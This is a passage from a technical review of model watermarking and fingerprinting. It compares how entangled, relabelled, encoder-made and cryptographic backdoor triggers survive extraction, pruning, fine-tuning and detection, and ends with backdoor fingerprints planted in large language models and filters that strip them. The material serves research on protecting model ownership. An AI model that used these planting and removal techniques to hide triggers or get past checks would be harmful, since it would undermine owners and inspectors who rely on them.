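Owners can strengthen the watermark by accepting lower accuracy on the task. A larger κ, which gives the soft nearest neighbour loss more weight, pushed the success rate towards 100% but lowered accuracy significantly. On Fashion-MNIST, extraction could remove the watermark when training used more than three ordinary batches per mixed batch, while accuracy fell sharply when it used less than one. Even with identical settings, some of the 90 possible pairs of source and target class produced much weaker watermarks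 than others.

A separate experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the link between entanglement and survival. When they added the SNNL to their own class-feature watermark, the success rate in extracted copies rose from 57.33% to 73.33%.

### Pruning and disentangling

A thief who has extracted a model can also edit its parameters, for instance by pruning the neurons that fire least on ordinary inputs. Jia and colleagues pruned extracted copies with entangled watermarks. The watermark's success rate fell below 20% only after accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped by more than 40 points, which made the copy useless to a thief.

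Fine-pruning, which retrains the network after removing neurons, worked better, but even in the thief's best case the watermark's success rate was around 20% after half the neurons were removed. The retraining may have helped preserve the watermark, because the owner's watermarked model had labelled the images used. Jia and colleagues point out that such labels contain information about the watermark even when the images are ordinary. A thief with a modest number of independently labelled images could avoid this problem.

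Lee and colleagues also found that entangled watermarks resisted simple pruning, although they removed the smallest weights rather than the least active neurons. On CIFAR-100, pruning lowered the watermark's success rate from 62.76% to 61.98%. The researchers did not subtract the rate for unmarked models from either figure.

The thief can also apply the owner's method in reverse. In this disentangling attack, the thief guesses the source and target classes, makes imitation triggers, and extracts the model with a negative κ, which pushes the imitation triggers away from the target class during training.

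| Task | Before the attack | Wrong pair of classes | Right pair of classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.81% | 22.82% | 6.34% |
| MNIST | 41.62% | 30.14% | 0.08% |

Even a wrong guess removed more than half of the watermark's effect on Fashion-MNIST, though enough remained for the owner to claim ownership. A correct guess removed almost all of the effect on both tasks. Jia and colleagues argue that finding the right pair would require training a model for each of the 90 possible pairs, which defeats the purpose of stealing one.

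That argument is weaker than it looks, because Jia and colleagues assume the thief already knows the trigger whenever the owner makes triggers from the task's own images. The thief could stamp the trigger on a few images from each class, send them to the owner's model and see which class gets an unexpected answer. This takes ten small batches of queries and no training. The watermark's protection depends on keeping the trigger secret, and they accept that a thief who knows the trigger and all the settings can remove the watermark completely.

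### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

Three groups have tested entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and their results differ enormously.

| Study | Accuracy of marked model | Success rate, marked model | Success rate, extracted copy | Rate for unmarked models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | 85.41% | 25.74% | 18.74% | Subtracted |
| Lee and colleagues | 93.10% | 15.54% | 52.02% | Not subtracted |
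| Xiao and colleagues | 91.98% | 99.88% | 99.65% | Not subtracted (17.53%) |

Counting methods explain only a little of the difference in success rates. Subtracting the unmarked rate from Xiao and colleagues' result still leaves about 82%. Network quality doesn't explain the difference either, because Lee and colleagues had the most accurate model and the lowest success rate. They ran the original code and regard their result as consistent with the original.

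Entanglement probably doesn't explain the poor result in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, because the network also learned only 19.90% of the ordinary watermark. Adi and colleagues had taught CIFAR-10 networks their entire watermark. This suggests that the cause was something both of the original watermarks shared, such as the triggers or the training procedure. The triggers were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset rather than altered CIFAR-10 images.

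Xiao and colleagues used a trigger set equal to 5% of the training data and describe their settings as "optimized", but they don't give the κ or the pair of classes that produced the 99.88%. Their model also lost more accuracy. It was 1.57 points less accurate than an unmarked model, while the original entangled model was only 0.41 points less accurate than one with an ordinary watermark. Different triggers and a greater emphasis on the watermark could together explain the gap, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

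In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the extracted copy gave the owner's answer more than three times as often as the marked model did. Without the rate for unmarked models, we cannot tell how much of the copy's 52.02% comes from the watermark. A copy trained on limited data might put many unfamiliar pictures in the target class regardless of the watermark.

The thieves' queries also differed. Jia and colleagues used only the owner's training images, but the other two groups added images from outside the task. The answers to these images could reveal more about how the owner's model treats unusual inputs, including triggers. This might be why an ordinary watermark did much better than expected in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, with success rates of 42.96% and 39.44% after two kinds of extraction. They attribute this to using very few triggers, only 0.3% of the data, which tends to increase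 entanglement even without the SNNL.

### Fine-tuning and transfer learning

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new data. If that data contains only ordinary inputs, it doesn't reinforce the owner's false labels, so the watermark may fade. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked models on half of the test images plus pictures from other data sets, all labelled by the stolen model. The entangled watermark's success rate fell from 81.25% to 27.34% on traffic signs and from 60.94% to 2.68% on TinyImageNet, while accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points in either case. On MNIST, the watermark's success rate fell only from 100% to 99.81%.

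Retraining can sometimes recover a faded watermark. Ngo and colleagues studied backdoor watermarks generally and found that retraining a fine-tuned model on the owner's original, unmarked training data can restore the owner's answers, up to 100% of them for some kinds of trigger. This works only if fine-tuning has not moved the parameters too far. It probably works because the model is still close to its old solution and the original data pulls it back. The owner would need a way to retrain the suspect model, either through the thief's service, if it lets customers fine-tune the model, or through a neutral party.

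In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) made the first broad comparison of watermarks and removal attacks to include entangled watermarks. They tested their own implementations of eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that no scheme withstood every attack. An attack counted as successful if it pushed the watermark below the level needed to claim ownership and lowered the stolen model's accuracy by at most five points.

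Unlike most of the other watermarks, the entangled watermark survived extraction on both data sets when the copy had the same architecture as the original. When the architectures differed, it survived on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Transfer learning removed the entangled watermark on both. The thief starts with a network already trained on other pictures and trains it further on answers from the owner's model. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark depends partly on simple features in the early layers. A pretrained network already has its own early features, so it doesn't need to learn the owner's. On ImageNet, the attack took 23 hours of computing and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 to train a network from scratch.

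Jia and colleagues had reported that their watermark survives transfer learning, but they tested a network that already contained the watermark. They took an extracted classifier for German traffic signs and trained it further on another set of signs. Retraining only the last layers left the watermark unaffected, and retraining all the layers weakened it only at high learning rates. In the later study, the thief instead starts from a network that has never had the watermark.

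### A measure of entanglement and a theorem about it

Xiao and colleagues tried to put the link between entanglement and survival on a firmer footing. They call their score, the lowest cosine similarity in any layer, representation entanglement (RE):

RE = min over layers l of |m_l(W) · m_l(D)| / (‖m_l(W)‖ ‖m_l(D)‖)

where m_l(W) is the average representation of the triggers in layer l, and m_l(D) is the average for ordinary inputs. They take the lowest value because they regard the least similar layer as a bottleneck for extraction.

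To support this, they prove that extraction fails for a linear model if the answers the owner wants copied are at right angles to all the answers the thief has collected. Such a copy can only combine the collected answers, so it can't produce one at right angles to all of them. But the model is supposed to answer "7" when shown a stamped 1, and the thief has collected many "7" answers from genuine 7s. So the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary watermarks get lost.

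In their experiments with several watermarks and malicious backdoors, copies with a higher RE kept more of the owner's answers, and the success rate dropped sharply once RE fell below 0.3. Even simple sticker triggers survived extraction when their RE was high enough. However, RE is a weak indicator of whether a detector can find the triggers, because it compares only averages, and two groups can have the same average without overlapping.

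A second theorem connects RE with resistance to removal:

‖φ(W)φ(D)ᵀ‖ ≥ N_W · N_D · RE

N_W is the number of triggers and N_D is the number of ordinary inputs. For each input, φ lists how much the network's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. The left side measures how much triggers and ordinary inputs depend on the same parameters. The more they do, the harder it should be for a thief to erase the watermark by changing the network's answers to triggers without also disturbing the ordinary task.

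The theorem covers only the step from RE to shared parameters. Xiao and colleagues rely on earlier backdoor research for the step from shared parameters to resistance. For the theorem, they assume a plain, fully connected ReLU network with a single output number, which is much simpler than the ResNet-18 in their experiments.

The inequality also needs an unstated condition. It fails, for example, for a network that computes v · max(0, wx) with v = w = 1, when the only trigger and the only ordinary input are both x = 0.5. Each input has φ = (0.5, 0.5), so the left side is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The two inputs are identical, so RE is 1 and the theorem requires the left side to be at least 1. The proof leaves out the lengths of the average representations, and the bound can fail when activations are small. Sharing parameters may well make removal harder, but the evidence for that comes more from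 experiments than from this proof.

### Attacking the boundary between 1s and stamped 1s

The removal attack of Xiao and colleagues exploits the fact that a watermarked network, entangled or not, must label two nearly identical pictures differently. It must label a plain 1 as "1" and a stamped 1 as "7", so a decision boundary, where the label switches, must lie between them. A thief who disturbs the network's answers around ordinary images may destroy that boundary without learning what the trigger looks like.

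The thief needs the stolen model's parameters and a small set of ordinary labelled images, 5% of the training data in the CIFAR-10 tests. The thief makes large changes to some of these images, in directions chosen using the network's gradients, and gives the altered versions random labels. The thief then fine-tunes the network on both the altered and unaltered images. As part of the fine-tuning, the thief resets the final layer and adds a penalty that pushes its weights away from their old values.

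On CIFAR-10, this cut the entangled watermark's success rate from 99.88% to 8.75%, below the 17.53% for unmarked models. Accuracy fell only from 91.98% to 91.44%. The random labels caused most of the drop in the watermark's success rate, since the attack still reduced it to 12.30% without the changes to the final layer.

Xiao and colleagues state that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but their own results support this less clearly. The table shows success rates after their attack and after three of the earlier methods. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

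| Removal method | CIFAR-10, marked model | CIFAR-10, extracted copy | Imagenette, marked model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.88% | 99.65% | 99.95% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.99% | 81.67% | 98.72% |
| Reconstructing and unlearning the trigger (BTI-DBF) | 12.65% | 10.21% | 92.59% |
| Shifting the final layer (FST) | 23.55% | 5.31% | 69.14% |
| Boundary attack | 8.75% | 5.88% | 10.55% |

The boundary attack is the only one of the four that worked in all three settings. On CIFAR-10, however, BTI-DBF also removed the watermark from the marked model, and FST did slightly better than the boundary attack on the extracted copy, although both lowered accuracy more.

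A real thief could have trouble choosing the attack's settings. Xiao and colleagues tried nine combinations against the entangled watermark on CIFAR-10. Six cut the watermark's success rate to 8.75% or less, but the other three left it between 30.95% and 90.99%. A thief has no triggers with which to measure this rate and so can't tell whether the attack has worked. The safest choice is therefore an aggressive setting. The three strongest combinations left a success rate of at most 4.02%, with accuracy between 88.19% and 89.51%, a loss of roughly two and a half to four points.

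The reasoning behind the attack also depends on triggers being altered versions of ordinary images. Images of house numbers, like those used as triggers in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, may lie far from any picture of an animal or vehicle. If they do, scrambling the network's answers near ordinary pictures might leave the watermark intact.

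## Can trigger inputs be made fully indistinguishable?

Trigger inputs can't be made fully indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They can look exactly the same, but a marked network has to produce different outputs for them than networks without the watermark do, so a thief who also has an unmarked network can compare the two outputs. How serious this is depends on whether a thief who already has a good network would bother to steal another.

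Entangled training usually starts from a conspicuous image, such as a stamped digit, and makes the network represent it more like an ordinary image. Other designs start from less conspicuous images.

### Ordinary images with false labels

The owner can take ordinary training images and change only their labels. For the digit reader, the owner might pick 50 unstamped 1s and train the network to read them as 7s. Namba and Sakuma proposed this kind of watermark in 2019. Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, call it a promising defence against query filtering, but object that such triggers are not tied to the owner's identity.

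A thief who looks only at the images cannot tell which are triggers, because the triggers come from the same source as the other images. Comparing the images with the answers reveals more. When Lee and colleagues did this, the only scheme they judged robust was one of this kind, but their detector still did better than chance on it.

In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) report a worse result for margin-based watermarking, a similar scheme whose triggers have randomly changed labels. Their thief uses the early layers of CLIP, a general-purpose image network, to turn each image into a list of features, then builds one Isolation Forest per class from a tenth of the training images. Filtering cut the watermark success rate from 99.80% to 75.20% on CIFAR-10, from 100% to 62.80% on CIFAR-100 and from 100% to 36.00% on Imagenette. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4.0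 to 6.6 points. The separate forests may explain why the filter worked, if the thief picks the forest that matches the network's answer. A cat photo that the network labels "dog" would then be compared only with dog photos, where it is more unusual than among photos in general.

Training on ordinary images with false labels also makes the network worse at recognising the class those images came from. Zhu and colleagues used relabelled but otherwise unaltered images from one CIFAR-100 class as triggers, and trained on them after every ordinary batch. The watermark survived extraction better than any they compared it with, but the network began to misclassify genuine images of that class. In the extreme case it misclassified all of them, which lowered overall accuracy by only about 1% because the class was one of a hundred. When the network was trained on the triggers less often, it recognised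 the class properly again, but the watermark quickly faded from extracted copies.

### Triggers made by an encoder

Li and Zhang train a network, the encoder, to generate the triggers. It takes an ordinary image and the owner's logo and produces an image that looks almost identical to the original. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's images from originals, while the encoder learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as originals. The owner's classifier is trained at the same time to give each altered image a randomly chosen label.

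The encoder's loss has four terms. Two penalise visible differences between its image and the original, one measured pixel by pixel and the other by overall structure. The third penalises the encoder when the discriminator recognises its images, and the fourth when the classifier fails to give the chosen label. The images must still differ somewhat from the originals so that the classifier can respond to the difference.

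Across 15 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, watermarked networks gave the owner's answer on more than 90% of triggers, compared with 9% to 13% for unmarked ones. To test detection, Li and Zhang assumed a thief who has a tenth of the training images, makes an equal number of triggers with the published procedure, and trains a detector on both. A small three-layer detector had an AUC of 0.5 on the new triggers, no better than guessing, but scored above 0.94 on four earlier kinds. With features from the early layers of ResNet-18, the AUC rose to 0.65 for the new triggers and 0.98 for the earlier ones.

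This test is fairly demanding in one respect, since the thief gets labelled examples of triggers. But neither detector used the classifier's answer. With ten classes and random labels, about nine in ten triggers are labelled as something other than what they show, so a thief who compared the picture with the classifier's answer might do much better.

### An invented class

Xiao and colleagues designed their class-feature watermark to avoid placing a boundary between an ordinary image and an altered copy of it, a weakness their own removal attack exploits. The owner collects images of several unrelated kinds of thing that the task doesn't cover and trains the network to treat them as one class, under the label of an existing class. For CIFAR-10, they took 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes absent from CIFAR-10. An unmarked network should assign the same images to many different classes.

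Foreign images might be easy to spot, so the owner also trains the network to represent them like ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues replace the SNNL with a simpler term called RepS, which measures the cosine similarity between the average representations of trigger and ordinary inputs. Their entanglement score uses the lowest value of this similarity, while RepS adds up the values from a chosen middle layer to the last one. Training subtracts a multiple of RepS from the loss, which pushes the two averages to point in the same direction. Unlike the SNNL, RepS has no temperature to tune and doesn't require comparing every trigger with every ordinary input.

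A further term keeps the triggers close to one another so that they still form a group after extraction. It penalises distances between triggers along the directions in which ordinary representations vary most, because Xiao and colleagues found that extraction distorts representations mainly along those directions. The table compares the versions on CIFAR-10. Similarity in the table means the lowest cosine similarity in any layer.

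| Terms added to training | Similarity | Accuracy of marked network | Success rate, extracted copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 | 93.70% | 57.33% |
| SNNL | 0.85 | 90.13% | 73.33% |
| RepS | 0.92 | 93.31% | 92.00% |
| RepS and the grouping term | 0.75 | 93.26% | 91.33% |

RepS did better than the SNNL in every column, but it's a weaker guarantee of hiding, because it compares only averages.

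Xiao and colleagues ran Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest on the last hidden layer of both a marked network and an extracted copy, using 1,200 CIFAR-10 queries. The highest AUC was 0.66, which makes the filter of little use to a thief. If the scores for ordinary images and triggers follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary images would catch only about 4% of the triggers. The estimate is about the same for the AUC of 0.65 in the encoder experiment.

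However, both detectors look for isolated points, and Xiao and colleagues note that they treated these triggers as points in unusually dense regions, which is what the grouping term should produce. A thief with a log of queries could instead look for small, tight clusters, as activation clustering does. The two outlier detectors failed, with an AUC of 0.66, but a detector designed to find clusters might succeed.

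### Triggers with the right label

In every design so far, the network gives a wrong or arbitrary answer to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues argue that false labels also make a network easier to attack. They searched for a single change to fewer than 0.5% of an image's pixels that would make a network misclassify as many images as possible. On Imagenette, this attack succeeded 2.44% of the time against unmarked networks and 83.20% against networks with entangled watermarks.

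Zhu and colleagues' own triggers are images that a person would classify easily but an ordinary network gets wrong. The owner trains the marked network to get them right. Zhu and colleagues make the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture of the requested class appears. They adjust the starting noise, the intermediate steps and the finished picture to make a classifier more likely to misclassify the image.

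An unusually good network might classify these images correctly without being a copy. The owner therefore keeps a control set of similar images that the marked network still gets wrong, and subtracts a suspect network's score on the controls from its score on the triggers. A copy should do well only on the triggers, whereas a strong network that isn't a copy should do well on both. For unmarked networks, the difference in scores was between −1% and 0.2%.

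Zhu and colleagues also tested these triggers against the CLIP filter. The table shows the share of correct answers lost to filtering, calculated from the scores before and after. For triggers, "correct" means the answer the owner wants.

| Data set | Entangled watermark, ordinary images | Entangled watermark, triggers | Right-label watermark, ordinary images | Right-label watermark, triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
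| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 21.0% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 82.6% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Imagenette | 5.4% | 38.6% | 4.9% | 6.6% |

The filter spoiled entangled triggers four to eight times as often as ordinary images, but it spoiled right-label triggers only about as often as ordinary images, so against those it did little better than picking queries at random. Checking whether the answer matches the picture shouldn't help much against right-label triggers either, because the two agree. Of the designs here, right-label triggers were the hardest to detect, although this result comes from a single filter that doesn't use the stolen network's activations.

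### Matching the hidden representations

Research on malicious backdoors has gone further in hiding triggers inside the network. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2020) added a discriminator trained to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones using a hidden layer's activations. The classifier is trained both to do its task and to make the discriminator fail. The SNNL measures mixing in one fixed way, whereas a discriminator can penalise any difference it learns to detect. For example, a capable discriminator would learn the pattern of odd and even numbers that the SNNL misses, and training would have to remove it. The attack evaded detectors that rely on separate clusters or unusual directions in the representation.

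In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues achieved something similar by changing only the training data. They added the trigger to some images but kept the correct labels, so the network had to take into account the rest of the image as well as the trigger. They also used weaker or partial triggers in training and the full trigger in the attack, which made the representations of the training triggers more varied.

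Such attacks are a reason to look beyond a single layer or a single kind of pattern, as TED++ and Beatrix do. Qi's group also proposed confusion training, which retrains a network on the suspect data together with randomly labeled clean images. The random labels stop the network from learning the ordinary task, so any examples it still fits probably contain the trigger. A thief who has only the finished network can't use this method, because it requires the training set that contains the triggers.

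An owner could borrow both hiding techniques, but training against a discriminator removes only the differences it can find in the layers it examines, and the thief could use a better discriminator. This training also can't change what the image shows.

### No layer knows more than the image

The image sets an upper limit on what any detector can learn from the layers. Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q the distribution of triggers. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

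TV(P, Q) = maximum over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If A is the set of inputs a detector flags, the total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible gap, over all choices of A, between the share of triggers in A and the share of ordinary inputs in A. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. On equal numbers of triggers and ordinary inputs, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

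A hidden layer computes a representation h(x) from an image x. Anyone who has the network and the image can compute h(x) too, so every detector that reads the layer is also a detector that reads the image. This gives a form of the data-processing inequality:

TV(h(P), h(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

If triggers and ordinary inputs had the same distribution, no layer of any fixed network could separate them. Even a perfect match in every hidden layer would not be enough, because the thief could still examine the pixels. For example, a network that ignored the corner of the image would represent a 1 with a square stamped there exactly as it represents an unstamped 1, but anyone looking at the image could still see the square.

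In real tests, such as those of activation clustering, detectors often worked much better on hidden layers than on pixels. This is consistent with the inequality, which is about the best possible detector. A layer discards a lot of irrelevant variation, so a simple detector can find a difference that was already in the image but hard to extract.

If the owner makes triggers by relabelling ordinary images picked at random, nobody can tell them from other ordinary images without the network. But the network's weights depend on which images the owner picked, so a thief who has the weights has some information about the choice.

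### Asking another network

Suppose the marked network gives the owner's answer on a share a of the triggers, and an unrelated network does so on a share b. The two networks must then disagree on at least a − b of the triggers. If they disagree on a share d of ordinary inputs, a detector that flags every disagreement shows that

TV(P, Q) ≥ a − b − d

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Adi and colleagues, a was 1 and b was 0.07. The two networks' error rates on ordinary images add up to about 12.8%, so d was at most that. The distance is therefore at least 0.80, so the best possible detector would be right at least 90% of the time on equal numbers of trigger and ordinary images. The distance can be 0 only if the marked network disagrees with unrelated networks no more often on triggers than on ordinary images, and its answers would then be poor evidence of copying.

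The usual reply is that a thief with a good unrelated network had little need to steal one. This is true for the simplest filter, which uses the unrelated network's answer whenever the two networks disagree. The service then always returns the unrelated network's answer, so the stolen network contributes nothing. Answering disputed queries at random is usually worse, and could lower accuracy to about 88.5% with the two CIFAR-10 networks.

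A thief can be more selective, however, and use the stolen network only where a mediocre free network is not confident. Suppose the free network is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 ordinary images and gets 7,960 of those right, but gets only half of the other 2,000 right. Its overall accuracy is 89.6%. The stolen network does equally well on the 8,000 and gets 1,700 of the other 2,000 right, for an overall accuracy of 96.6%. Combining the two networks also gives 96.6%, so stealing was still worthwhile. But when the free network confidently classifies a stamped 1 as a 1, the service never returns the owner's answer for that image.

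The owner could respond by building triggers from hard images, which a weak network classifies with low confidence. Innocent networks would then make more varied mistakes, and some would match the owner's answer by accident. Zhu and colleagues' right-label triggers are partly protected if the free network has low confidence on them, but not if it confidently misclassifies them, because the service would then return the wrong answer. A thief may also have several unrelated networks, as in Hitaj and Mancini's voting attack.

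### A formal version of the reply

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, build the condition on the thief's resources into a definition of a watermark. The owner trains a classifier f with an error of at most ε and prepares a list of queries. The thief receives f and the queries and has to answer them. The scheme is a watermark if it satisfies four conditions:

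- Correctness: f does the ordinary task with an error of at most ε.
- Uniqueness: someone with the owner's resources can train a network without using f and answer the queries with an error of at most 2ε.
- Unremovability: every thief within a stated limit on resources gets more than 2ε of the queries wrong.
- Undetectability: no such thief can distinguish the queries from ordinary inputs much better than by guessing.

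Uniqueness and unremovability can both hold only if the thief has fewer resources than the owner. A thief with equal resources could ignore f, train an honest network and answer the queries correctly.

In their main theorem, Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence that lets the holder of a network notice attacks on it, or a "transferable attack", a set of queries that look ordinary but fool every network trained with comparable resources. They measure resources by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary logical operations. If the owner needs S operations, the watermark in the theorem is secure only against thieves with fewer than about √S/log S. For an owner who uses a trillion operations, that is fewer than a million. They also construct tasks that have such watermarks, but these too are secure only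 against thieves much weaker than the owner.

Transferable attacks show that a query completely hidden by cryptography can still be useless for proving ownership. In one constructed task, the inputs are points on a circle, and a classifier must predict which side of a hidden line each point is on. Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and encrypts that point. Without the key, no filter can distinguish it from any other encrypted point. But the query is hard for every network with comparable resources, including independently trained ones, so a wrong answer isn't evidence of who trained the network.

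### Undetectable networks and detectable queries

Cryptographers also study "undetectable backdoors", but the term describes the network, not the query. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether anyone can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. They were worried about a dishonest company that trains networks for others, but an owner could use the same constructions as watermarks.

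Their simplest backdoor is a checksum. The trainer divides the input's numbers into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits, one per group. The network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers and compares the result with that group's bit. If all n match, the backdoor controls the output. With n = 30, an input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing by accident, but the trainer can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the string in the network can do the same.

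A digital signature solves this problem. It uses a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input into a message w, a bit y for the desired answer and a signature σ. With h as the original network, the new one computes

h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

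Someone who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find any input on which h and h′ differ. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions), as does most of cryptography. Seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The construction works with any network.

This construction does not hide a watermark's triggers from a thief, because the stolen network contains the public key it uses to check signatures. The thief can run the same check on each incoming query and catch every trigger, with practically no false alarms. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the verification logic is explicit in the weights and easy to find by inspecting them. Even a thief who knew nothing about signatures might notice it, because the neurons that activate for a valid signature stay inactive on every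 ordinary input, which is the most extreme form of the separation seen in the 32-neuron experiment.

Extraction would also remove this watermark completely. If nobody can find an input on which h and h′ differ, a thief who queries h′ gets exactly the answers h would have given, so no information about the signature check can pass to the copy.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) implements the signature construction for image classifiers and uses it for watermarking, user authentication and tracking who uses a model. Its guarantees hold only if outsiders can query the model but not read its weights. The paper leaves outsiders who can read the weights, such as a thief running a direct copy, to future work.

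### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

For certain small networks, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, which holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. These networks have one hidden layer of random Fourier features:

answer = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. Each cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

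Without k, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart efficiently would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar construction for random ReLU networks, based on the presumed difficulty of finding a small hidden structure in noisy data.

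*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) states that the level of access to the network determines how detectable the secret trigger is. But both definitions give the inspector a network to examine, never a trigger. Once a trigger arrives, this network can give it away. For two ordinary inputs x and y, the average product of their cosines over many features is about

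½ e^(−2π²‖x − y‖²)

which is never negative. For the trigger x + k, every cosine has the opposite sign, so the average becomes negative. If the thief has an ordinary input at a distance of 0.1 from x, the average is about 0.41 for x and −0.41 for the trigger. The thief can compute this without knowing k. The thief does need ordinary inputs reasonably close to x, but if there were none, the network would have trouble learning the task.

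A thief might be able to disable a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. This defence cancels any backdoor that relies on a change much smaller than the noise, though more noise also makes the network less accurate. An owner who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, but that makes the trigger easier to see. The nearly invisible triggers of Li and Zhang might be vulnerable to this defence, although Goldwasser and colleagues didn't test it on watermarks.

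### Newer constructions

Later work has raised two objections to the random-feature result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random weights from a known distribution, whereas the weights of a pretrained network have no known distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say that someone without the secret vector can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the backdoor's. An owner therefore could not prove knowledge of a secret by flipping an answer with a small change to the input.

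Bogdanov and colleagues propose the reverse kind of backdoor for deeper networks, in which adding a secret vector z changes the input a lot but leaves the output almost unchanged. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel brightness values are.

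The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is then about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance limits how well any inspector can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power, whereas the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues covers only efficient inspectors. The limit is negligible only if the first layer compresses heavily. Even with hundredfold compression, √(m/n) is 0.1.

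The owner can prove ownership by querying the model on an input of all zeros and on z, then showing that the two outputs are unusually close. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. The same comparison works with any image x and its altered version x + z. In one test with Fashion-MNIST, the output for a picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the output for its altered version than to the output for a different boot.

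In this design, x and x + z have nearly the same representation from the first layer on, so a detector that reads hidden layers can hardly flag one and pass the other. The change is still in the pixels, where an autoencoder might find it. The thief can also store the representation of every query and look for two different images whose representations nearly match. Ordinary customers would almost never send such a pair, since finding one without z is infeasible, so a match would identify the owner's test as soon as the second query arrived. If the service returned only class labels, the owner couldn't measure how close the two outputs are, and the proof would fail even without a detector.

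## Do the same problems arise in language models and other large models?

Most of the same problems arise in large models. The owner of a large language model can train it to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, and the owner of an image generator can train it to change its pictures when a secret phrase appears. In language models, researchers usually call this kind of backdoor watermark a fingerprint. It identifies the model itself, unlike watermarks on the text or images that a model produces.

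A thief also has more opportunities to interfere with a language model than with a digit reader, which returns one of ten labels. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A thief who runs the model sees all these probabilities and can interfere at any step.

### From conspicuous prompts to ordinary questions

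Xu and colleagues proposed Instructional Fingerprinting in 2024. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's template. The prompt asks the model to decrypt a message and adds a hint, in capitals, that this is a fingerprint message. The reply is "Based on my fingerprint, the decryption is", followed by a secret text. The training data also include examples where the same request contains random strings and the reply is an apology, so that the model doesn't give the secret reply to everything.

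This prompt is about as conspicuous as an abstract image sent to a digit classifier. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier attack that looks for words such as "FINGERPRINT" and "SECRET". That attack suppressed all of Xu and colleagues' fingerprints but none from two other designs.

One of those two is Implicit Fingerprint, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The owner has a language model write a natural-looking reply whose choice of words encodes a secret key. Another model then writes a question that fits the reply but that an unmarked model would answer differently. The question and the reply both look normal, but the owner still checks whether the suspect model returns that exact reply.

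*CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, so a filter that reads one message at a time could miss it. *MEraser* (2025), which proposes a way to erase fingerprints, finds a tension in all existing designs between hiding the trigger and making verification robust.

### Filtering by wording

A thief can look for strange wording without knowing any keywords. Nasery and colleagues measure strangeness by log-perplexity:

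log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p is the probability that a small language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the result is about 1.5. If each has a probability of 0.0001, the result is 9.2. The thief refuses any prompt whose result is above a cut-off, chosen using real conversations between people and chatbots.

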